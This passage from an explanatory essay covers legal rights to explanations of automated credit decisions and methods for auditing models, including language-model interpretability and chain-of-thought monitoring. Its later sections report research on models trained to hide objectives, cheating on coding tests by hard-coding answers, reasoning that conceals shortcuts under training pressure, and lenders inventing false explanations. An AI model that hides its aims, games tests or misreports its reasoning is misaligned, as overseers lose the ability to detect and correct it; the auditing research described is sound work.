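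An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new, and she went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

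The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. They also required the agency to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that lost her the contract.

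The judgment in effect requires a faithful explanation, because the words "actually applied" rule out one that is merely plausible. It does less to help people check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it, and warned that companies could otherwise send false information. The judges answered that question together with several others, and their answer requires a clear explanation but doesn't mention verification. CK can check that the agency has her date of birth right, but the judgment doesn't guarantee her the means to redo the calculation.

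The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

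This could work quite well for the refused loan applicant. The lender would send her a page in plain language and send the authority the formula, which the authority could use to recalculate her score. But the authority needs staff who can do this, and applicants may have to wait years. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna.

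*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a company that uses a high-risk system to make a decision about someone. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose lender has a loan officer review the model's recommendation. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

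Researchers disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. *Déjà vu?*, a journal article comparing the two rights, concludes that they complement each other.

The new right in Article 86 probably helps nobody in December 2026. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex leaves its wording unchanged, but it concerns high-risk systems, and that category does not take effect for credit until December 2027. Neither text directly addresses whether an applicant can invoke the right before then. The exemption for older systems may extend the gap, since it covers "operators", a term that includes companies that only use a system. A private lender that keeps its old model unchanged might therefore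 never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR right already applies to it.

### Four ways to explain a refusal

Neither law prescribes a method. Suppose the lender's model scores each applicant and approves those who score at least 60. The refused applicant earns 28,000, owes 12,000 and scores 55. The lender could explain her refusal with any of four common methods, which would give quite different answers.

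LIME, which researchers introduced in 2016, builds a simple copy of the model that is meant to be accurate only near her application. The software makes many altered versions of the application, with a slightly higher income in one and slightly lower debts in another, and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving most importance to the versions closest to hers. Leaving out a step in which LIME first simplifies the features, the result might be

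score ≈ 55 + 2.5 × (income − 28) − 1 × (debts − 12),

with both amounts in thousands. Near her application, another 1,000 of income adds 2.5 points and another 1,000 of debt takes one away. The formula could be badly wrong for someone who earns 90,000.

SHAP, from 2017, starts from the applicants' average score, say 65, and divides the ten-point difference between that and her 55 among her features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose SHAP gives the software only her income and fills in the debts from other applicants' files. The expected score is then 59. With only her debts it is 63, and with both it is 55. When income comes first, it lowers the score by 6 points and debts lower it by another 4. When debts come first, they lower it by 2 and income by 8. SHAP averages over the two orders and attributes 7 points to income and 3 to debts.

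Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually estimates the average. The result also depends on whose files supply the missing values. If the lender compared her only with other low earners, her income would seem to matter less.

Anchors, from 2018, looks for a rule that is enough to settle the decision, such as "income below 30,000 and debts above 10,000". The rule has a precision of 97% if the model refuses 97% of the applicants who fit it, and a coverage of 8% if 8% of all applicants fit it.

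A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her with an income of 30,000, or with debts of 7,000. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested, and it is probably the most useful of the four to someone who plans to apply again.

A true counterfactual can hide discrimination. Suppose the model adds five points for applicants from another ethnic group. The woman would have passed with an income of 30,000, as the lender told her, but she would also have passed on her present income if she had belonged to the other group. If the lender sends her only the first counterfactual, it misleads her even though the explanation is true.

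### Why one explanation proves so little

A lender can go further and invent its reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan call this the bouncer problem. In their version, the lender explains a second model instead of the one that made the decision. The second model uses only features the lender is allowed to use, and it reaches the same decision about the applicant.

A lender that refuses an applicant can always find a second model that uses only legitimate features and also refuses her. Every possible rule based on those features has an exact opposite, which approves everyone the rule refuses and refuses everyone it approves. Exactly one rule in each pair refuses the applicant, so half of all the legitimate rules would have refused her, and the lender can pick the one that sounds most reasonable.

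Le Merrer and Trédan give a procedure that does this automatically for decision trees, which are models that work through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the lender's tree first checks whether the applicant lives in the northern district, then refuses applicants who earn less than 30,000 if they live there and less than 20,000 if they don't. The woman lives in the north. The software deletes the question about the district, keeps the branch she went down, and produces the explanation "income below 30,000". Everything she can check about this explanation is correct, but an applicant from outside the district with the same income would get the loan.

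The proof deliberately places strict requirements on the dishonest company, which must give every user an explanation that matches the user's details and the decision. Real companies are often held to a lower standard. For example, Facebook has a button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement, but earlier research found its explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

### How often several requests expose a false reason

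People can still expose an invented reason by comparing their applications and the decisions they received. If a northerner and a southerner submit applications that are identical except for region, and the lender approves only the southerner, legitimate features such as income and debts cannot explain the difference. Every discriminatory model produces at least one such inconsistent pair, and a model that ignores the forbidden features produces none. One pair is therefore enough to show that the lender discriminates, but a checker who finds none can't rule out discrimination without trying every possible application.

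To see how rare these pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, each described by 24 features. They treated four of the features as forbidden. For each network, they set aside 50 customers, gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49, and counted how often the predicted credit risk changed. The last column below gives the number of pairs a checker would need to test for a 99% chance of finding at least one inconsistency, assuming each pair is an independent try.

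| Features swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

These numbers of pairs come from solving 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99 for n, where p is the share of predictions that changed. The paper prints larger numbers, from 160 to 2,555, which correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% it states. The networks also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points for all four features together, so some would have been far harder to catch than the average suggests.

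Entering random values for the forbidden features worked better, changing the prediction in 8.09% of attempts. But random values produce odd combinations that a company might recognise as a test.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude from the results that explanations from a remote service can't be trusted, and for the applicant they are right. She can't send the lender 107 pairs of applications, and the lender could block her if she tried. An auditor with black-box access could easily test even 1,704 pairs, as long as the lender answers with its real model. The researchers also didn't train these networks to discriminate. A lender that gave ethnicity a large weight would produce inconsistent pairs much more often.

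### How much data it takes to check explanations

A consumer group might avoid special queries by collecting the decisions and explanations that thousands of real applicants received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many the group would need.

They treat a local explanation as having two parts. One is a region around the applicant, such as "incomes from 27,000 to 29,000 and debts from 11,000 to 13,000". The other is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model for everyone in that region, such as "refuse". The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a limit γ, say 10%, and wants to know what share of all applicants received an explanation whose error reaches it:

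L = Pr(error of an applicant's explanation ≥ γ).

The auditor can estimate an explanation's error only from other people the explanation covers. Suppose the lender's file contains 2,000 decisions. If an explanation covers 8% of applicants, the auditor can check it against about 160 people in the file. If it covers one applicant in 1,000, the auditor will have about two. Even if the rule were wrong for 30% of the people it covers, both would have been refused, as the rule predicts, almost half the time.

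Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write λ for the smallest share of cases that any of the explanations covers, and ε for the margin of error the auditor will accept. They prove that an auditor can fail if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. If the explanations cover a tenth as many people, the auditor needs about ten times as many cases. The paper also describes a checking method for which an amount of data proportional to 1/λ is enough, so the estimate is about right from both directions.

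The theorem assumes that the auditor gets a random sample of cases, without choosing which ones to ask about, and that the model makes yes-or-no decisions. The auditor's margin must be below 1/48 (about two percentage points), γ below one third, and the smallest coverage λ below the square of the margin. At least one feature must vary continuously, as income does, so the proof doesn't cover tables made up entirely of categories.

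It is also a worst-case result. For any auditor, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. A particular lender's explanations may be easier to check, but an auditor who doesn't trust the lender can't assume they are.

Coverage can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all the cases lie on three spheres, one inside another. The model answers yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. An explanation can use a ball of any size as its region, but must separate yes from no within it using a single flat boundary. This is like removing an orange's peel with one straight cut, where only a tiny slice can come away without flesh.

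For a point on the outer sphere, any such explanation provably either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. An accurate explanation therefore covers at most one case in three with two features, one in 81 with five, one in 19,683 with ten, and about one in 94 billion with 24, the number in the German bank data. Real loan data doesn't lie on spheres, so these limits aren't predictions about a real lender. But the proof shows that even a very simple pattern can make accurate explanations too narrow to check.

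Images are probably the worst case in practice. Some methods explain a decision about a photograph by highlighting the pixels that mattered, but the explanation makes sense for almost no other photograph. Tables with few columns are easier, because a rule about two or three columns can cover a good share of the people. Anchors looks for rules with wide coverage, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider its explanations auditable for such tables. The earlier rule about income and debts, which has a coverage of 8%, is an example. If lenders had to state the coverage of every explanation they send, a regulator could see which ones it could test against a file of past decisions.

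SHAP falls outside the theorem because its contributions don't define a region or a rule for the people in it. If the lender tells the applicant that her income lowered her score by seven points, it makes no clear prediction about anyone else, so she can't easily use other people's decisions to prove the explanation wrong.

An explanation can pass this check and still mislead, because a false rule may match every decision on file, as in the earlier example of the low-income district. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore consider a low error necessary but not sufficient for trust.

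### When explanations make an audit shorter

If the lender is honest, its explanations can save the auditor a great deal of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to some feature, meaning that changing that feature alone would sometimes change the decision. For example, the auditor might suspect that postcode is standing in for race in loan decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If 1% of all such pairs would get different decisions, the auditor needs to try about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

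With counterfactuals, one query can be enough. Suppose the lender uses the weighted sum given above for every applicant and reports the smallest overall change that would reverse each decision. For the refused woman, that change is about 1,720 more income and 690 less debt. The ratio is 2.5 to 1, the same as that of the model's weights for income and debts. The change doesn't include postcode, so its weight must be zero. If the model used postcode as a numerical feature, the smallest change would have altered it too.

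This works only for weighted sums, and only if the auditor knows that the model is one. Decision trees take more queries. Here the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision, and the auditor looks for the suspect feature along it. If it isn't there, the auditor alters the application so that it goes down a different branch, and tries again. Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees. The average number of queries it took to find the feature was far lower than with random testing:

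| Data and feature | Questions and outcomes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit-card default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit-card default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All of these trees used the feature in question, so the table shows how quickly an auditor can detect a model that uses it. Confirming that a model does not use the feature takes longer, because the auditor has to explore every branch. The number of queries could approach the size of the tree.

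Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case, they gave the auditor no information beyond what the decisions alone provided. In an experiment on the income data with more typical anchors, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a weighted-sum model equally well.

All these savings disappear if the lender lies. A lender could delete forbidden questions from its trees before explaining them, and those are the questions the auditor is looking for. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if a substitute model produces all the decisions and explanations, no auditor can detect the substitution from the answers. They suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

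If the decisions are real and only the explanations are in doubt, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more test applications than the explanations save. Under the standard bound that the paper uses, estimating a rule's precision to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 test applications. An auditor who skips the explanations needs only 59 random pairs, or 118 applications, for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in 5% of pairs. The paper advises ignoring anchors when a provider is likely to lie.

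The auditor can easily check part of a counterfactual by submitting the woman's application with an income of 30,000 and seeing whether the model approves it. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is harder, and for some kinds of model it takes an impractical amount of computing. But a search may still find, for example, that changing only her postcode also gets her approved, in which case the lender has left out a reason she would want to know about.

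### Checking with the model, or using a readable one

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward for complex systems is to give auditors more access to the model, though they leave open what kind. For many explanations, just letting the auditor choose the queries would help a lot. An auditor who doubts a rule that covers one applicant in 19,683 can make up 300 applications that fit it instead of waiting for such people to apply. If the model refuses them all, the rule is probably wrong for no more than 1% of applications of that kind. Made-up inputs have to resemble real ones, which is easier to arrange for loan applications than for photographs.

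With the model and its data, the auditor could also rerun LIME or SHAP and compare the result with the letter the applicant received. To make this possible, the lender must keep the version of the model it used when it refused her, along with the settings and comparison files it used for the explanation. The 2025 judgment gives authorities a way to get this material despite trade secrets. The applicant still has to trust the authority's result, unless the lender supplies a cryptographic proof that it computed the explanation correctly.

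Explanations can expose secrets. A single counterfactual reveals the relative weights of every feature in a weighted-sum model. That makes it very useful to an auditor, but it would be just as useful to a competitor. Lenders who object to detailed explanations therefore have a real concern, which supports the court's solution of showing the details to an authority first.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by having companies make important decisions with models that people can read directly, instead of opaque ones. In 2019 she argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. The lender could use a scorecard that adds points for income and a steady job and subtracts points for debts. The refused woman could then add up her own points. If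 her total was high enough for approval, she could prove that the lender had not decided by the published scorecard alone, without needing anyone else's data.

The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. London's warning about "lethal prejudice" in medicine, mentioned earlier, makes this objection forcefully. Rudin replies that for tabular data with meaningful columns, a readable model can often be just as accurate.

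In XAudit, larger trees were much more accurate on one dataset but only slightly more accurate on another. On the credit-card data, a tree more than four times as large raised accuracy only from 81.07% to 81.65%. On the forest data, accuracy rose from 77.92% for a tree with 119 questions and outcomes to 87.40% for one with 4,196. The comparison leaves out neural networks, which might do better than trees of either size. Still, the results suggest that the accuracy lost by using a simpler model depends heavily on the task, and that it may be small for credit. But over 100,000 applications, a difference of 0.58 points means 580 more wrong predictions, and some of those would be refusals of people who would have repaid.

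Rudin also proposed that companies should not use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. This seems a reasonable starting point for lending, since the lender has the data to compare the models and an auditor could repeat the comparison. Publishing the scorecard would give up the trade secret and might help some applicants game it, so a lender might prefer to show it only to the authority. The proposal is much less useful for systems that work with images or text, because a readable model that performs as well usually doesn't exist.

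## Explaining large models from their internals and written reasoning

Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a large language model. It reads the whole application, including bank statements and a letter from the applicant, and writes a decision. Methods such as SHAP, which assign each input feature a share of the decision, work much better on tables than on text like this.

SHAP is less informative for text than for tables, where "income" means the same thing for every applicant. The effect of a word in a letter depends on the words around it, and there may be thousands of them. If SHAP attributed a refusal mostly to the word "not", the regulator would learn little. SHAP also explains a single number, such as a credit score, while a language model writes hundreds of words, each of which depends on the ones it has already written.

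Knowing which words affected a model's answer may not explain why it gave that answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Gemma, an open model from Google. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the wrong range for a short function that produces random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", though it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A method that highlighted "max" and "min" would have identified the right words, but the auditor would still have had to work out that Gemma was relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

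Auditors of language models therefore also look for explanations in the model's activations and in the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. This reasoning is often called a chain of thought, and auditors can read it directly.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. The classifier for users' politics in the earlier example was a probe. To find out whether the lender's new model represents applicants' ethnicity, an auditor could build one like this:

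1. Collect 2,000 applications from people whose ethnicity the auditor knows.
2. Run the model on each application and record the activations at one layer of the network, usually a list of several thousand numbers.
3. Give each number a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible.
4. Try the probe on applications that played no part in choosing the weights.

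The usual method for the third step is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose a layer has only three activations, (0.2, 1.5, −0.3), the weights are (0, 2, 1) and b is −1. The sum is 0 + 3 − 0.3 − 1 = 1.7, so the probe puts the chance that this applicant belongs to group B at about 85%.

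*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses probes to try to distinguish reasoning that led a model to its answer from reasoning written to justify an answer it already had. With thousands of activations and only 2,000 applications, a probe can find coincidental patterns. To reduce this risk, the study compressed the activations to 50 numbers, tested each probe on data it wasn't trained on, and repeated the exercise 200 times with shuffled labels to see how well a probe could do by chance.

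An auditor who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things that nobody thought of. It approximates the activations as a sum of standard parts:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and each f is the strength of that direction in the present case. Researchers call the directions features, though they are different from the input features in the lender's old tables. There may be tens of thousands of them, but only a few should be active at a time. In a common version, the software learns the directions by minimising

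‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The first part is large if the sum rebuilds the activations badly, and the second is large if it uses too many directions too strongly. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Nobody specifies in advance what each feature should mean, so researchers or another AI model look at the texts in which a feature is strong and label it. If a feature is strong whenever an application mentions streets in the northern district, an auditor might label it "northern district" and wonder why the model tracks it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage.

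Natural-language autoencoders, a newer tool, describe activations in English instead of with a dictionary of directions. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured something about it. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this checks only whether the description contains enough to rebuild the activation, so a description can score well even if some of its claims are false. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

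### Testing whether a feature affects behaviour

As with the probe for users' politics, finding a "northern district" feature doesn't show that the model uses it. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

One way to test whether a feature affects a model's decisions is steering, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes as adding a scaled direction to the activations while the model writes. The auditor could subtract the "northern district" direction and run the same applications again. If the model now approved many of the northern applicants it had refused and treated everyone else as before, this would be good evidence that the feature matters. The auditor should also try random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance might change some answers.

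Steering can produce false leads too. Strong steering may put the model into a state that no real application would cause. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault that its researchers had planted in a language model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The fault concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have quirks, and one might, for example, give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

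The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing quirks of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model then exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could inspect its internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it queries. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team limited to queries did not.

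The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Teams could use a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active and notice ones connected with reward models. They could also find documents that described the quirks in plain English by searching the training data. Because all three successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data, their success doesn't show how well they would have done with the internals alone.

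The training data was also unusually helpful. A lender's model could learn to disfavour a district from thousands of past decisions without any document mentioning the policy. The experiment is strong evidence that a group of experts with wide access can find a hidden fault, but weaker evidence that any one tool works. One team's failure also doesn't prove that queries can't work.

One method used in the experiment needs no access to the model's internals. A chatbot normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation. If the auditor prompts it to write the user's next message instead, it may reveal things it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

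### Whether the tools help auditors

AuditBench extended the test to 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models these behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviours, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

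Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The success rates with the next two best tools were 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three tools required access to the target's internals.

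The results for the five tools that used internals depended on how the researchers had trained the targets. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and made almost no difference on another. On the two groups with the more effective training against confessions, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with a target that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that didn't need internals succeeded in 15 of 16.

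Sometimes the tool found the right clue but the auditor failed to use it. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might have made better use of such clues.

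Karvonen and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for unexpected answers, mostly to prompts from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. The researchers then asked Opus to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) than with the conversation alone. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result, and a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions did not change it.

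The tools' output usually mentioned both the topic of the edit and the behaviour, but not how they were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools could read activations but not alter them, so the experiment is not evidence against steering.

Planted faults are probably easier to find because they leave odd traces. If the concept of reward models appears in a model's processing when the user asks for a recipe, an auditor can see that it doesn't belong. When a word in the prompt causes the behavior, there may be nothing odd to notice. The planting method also matters. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily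 the tools exposed the quirk still varied widely. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training, and usually much harder when a new model had learned it by imitating another.

Sparse autoencoders do very well in some conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, "Lunaria Mousse". It removed the part of each model's activations that a set of reference models could account for, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. But it compared conversations that showed the objective with ordinary ones, and a real auditor may not know which conversations to compare.

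*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like the lender's case. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models gave true explanations, some gave false ones, and some had no training in explaining themselves. The table shows the percentage of decisions the auditor predicted correctly with different kinds of help.

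| Help besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The margins of error are about two points either way. Gradients and relevance patching, which both credit the input fields, were the only methods based on internals that consistently helped. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the model's calculation, did not consistently help. So the doubts about crediting inputs apply mainly to free text. If the lender's language model decides from a form with ten boxes, the older approach of crediting inputs may still be better.

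A true explanation from the model helped the auditor more than anything else, but the auditor had no way to tell it from a false one, which was worse than having no explanation.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) first selects questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it. Another AI model then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges this influence. If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges this in 30 of them, the score is 30%. Cases where the hint had no effect don't count, since there was nothing to acknowledge.

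Anthropic's 2025 study attracted a lot of attention because it found that reasoning models rarely acknowledge relying on hints. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate at less than 20%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much higher rates for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of 10,506 responses in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer, 55.4% acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer, 0.5% only in the final answer, and 11.8% in neither. The remaining 32% or so acknowledged it in both, so almost 88% acknowledged it in the reasoning.

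The scores of 20% and, a year later, 88% do not establish that written reasoning improved, because the models were different and studies use different hints and different standards for an acknowledgement. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely mentions a hint from reasoning that uses it as a reason. For example, a model might write "the user suggests C" and then defend C entirely on its merits. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement could change the score a great deal. Results for open-weight models also may not apply to the leading closed models.

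Given the 55.4% figure, however, a regulator who reads only the final answers will miss most of the influences that the reasoning reveals, so the lender should keep the reasoning in its logs.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which state an answer outright, with complex ones, from which the model has to calculate the answer. A model can copy a stated answer without mentioning it, but it usually needs to write down several steps of arithmetic, which lets a reader see that it used the hint. The effect, which earlier researchers had reported, held across 11 models. But a monitor can still miss the problem when the reasoning is necessary, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* suggests. A model may also settle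 on an answer early and keep writing, which research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative" reasoning.

A model needs no calculation to mark an applicant down for a foreign name, so it could refuse someone on that basis without leaving any sign in its written reasoning. Reasoning is more useful for catching elaborate misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, describes an AI monitor that looked for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

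### How training can change written reasoning

Companies can also make a model's written reasoning less informative through how they train it. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google was studying shortcuts, which are ways for a model to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought that it was taking far fewer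 shortcuts.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them without mentioning it. If the total rose by the same 26%, the model would have taken 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. That is far less than the 61% drop, which was in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model mentioned.

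Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Training may make a model's written reasoning misleading even without putting direct pressure on that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on models trained with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. These models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. An auditor should therefore ask about all of a model's training, not only the parts that targeted its reasoning, and check a sample of the model's work against its written reasoning.

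### What a regulator could rely on today

A regulator can use a model's internals and written reasoning to decide what to test. If the lender's model has a "northern district" feature, or if the words "northern address, higher risk" appear in its reasoning, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address, repeating each pair several times. The regulator would then rely on the model's decisions, which anyone with access to the model can check, rather than on the feature's label or the written reasoning that prompted the test. Follow-up tests like these are cheap. Karvonen and colleagues spent about one or two dollars on each complete investigation, which included 5 to 15 experiments.

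A failure to find anything is much weaker evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an auditor searches with a tool that finds 58% of such faults, like the best one in AuditBench. If the auditor never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5%.

On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, a 20% chance that the model had a hidden behavior would fall only to about 16%. Even these figures may be optimistic, since the AuditBench auditor knew that every model had something to find and could make ten guesses.

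Auditors can answer a narrower question more firmly, such as whether the lender's model represents applicants' ethnicity. If no probe can find ethnicity in the model, as in the earlier test, the result is more convincing when the probes cover every layer and easily recover other facts about applicants. The model could still discriminate through something closely related to ethnicity, such as district, so the auditor would need to probe for that too.

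## Checking a model that the company keeps secret

A regulator may want more than answers to queries, but the lender has good reasons to protect the records, data and weights that would let an outsider verify its claims.

The lender made thousands of loans, and lost money on some of them, to learn which borrowers repay. A competitor with a copy of the model would get that knowledge for free, and a fraudster could test false incomes on it until one was high enough. The training data contains financial details that customers never agreed to share with an auditor. Someone who stole the weights of a leading language model could run it without the developer's safety filters. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks could expose trade secrets and endanger the public.

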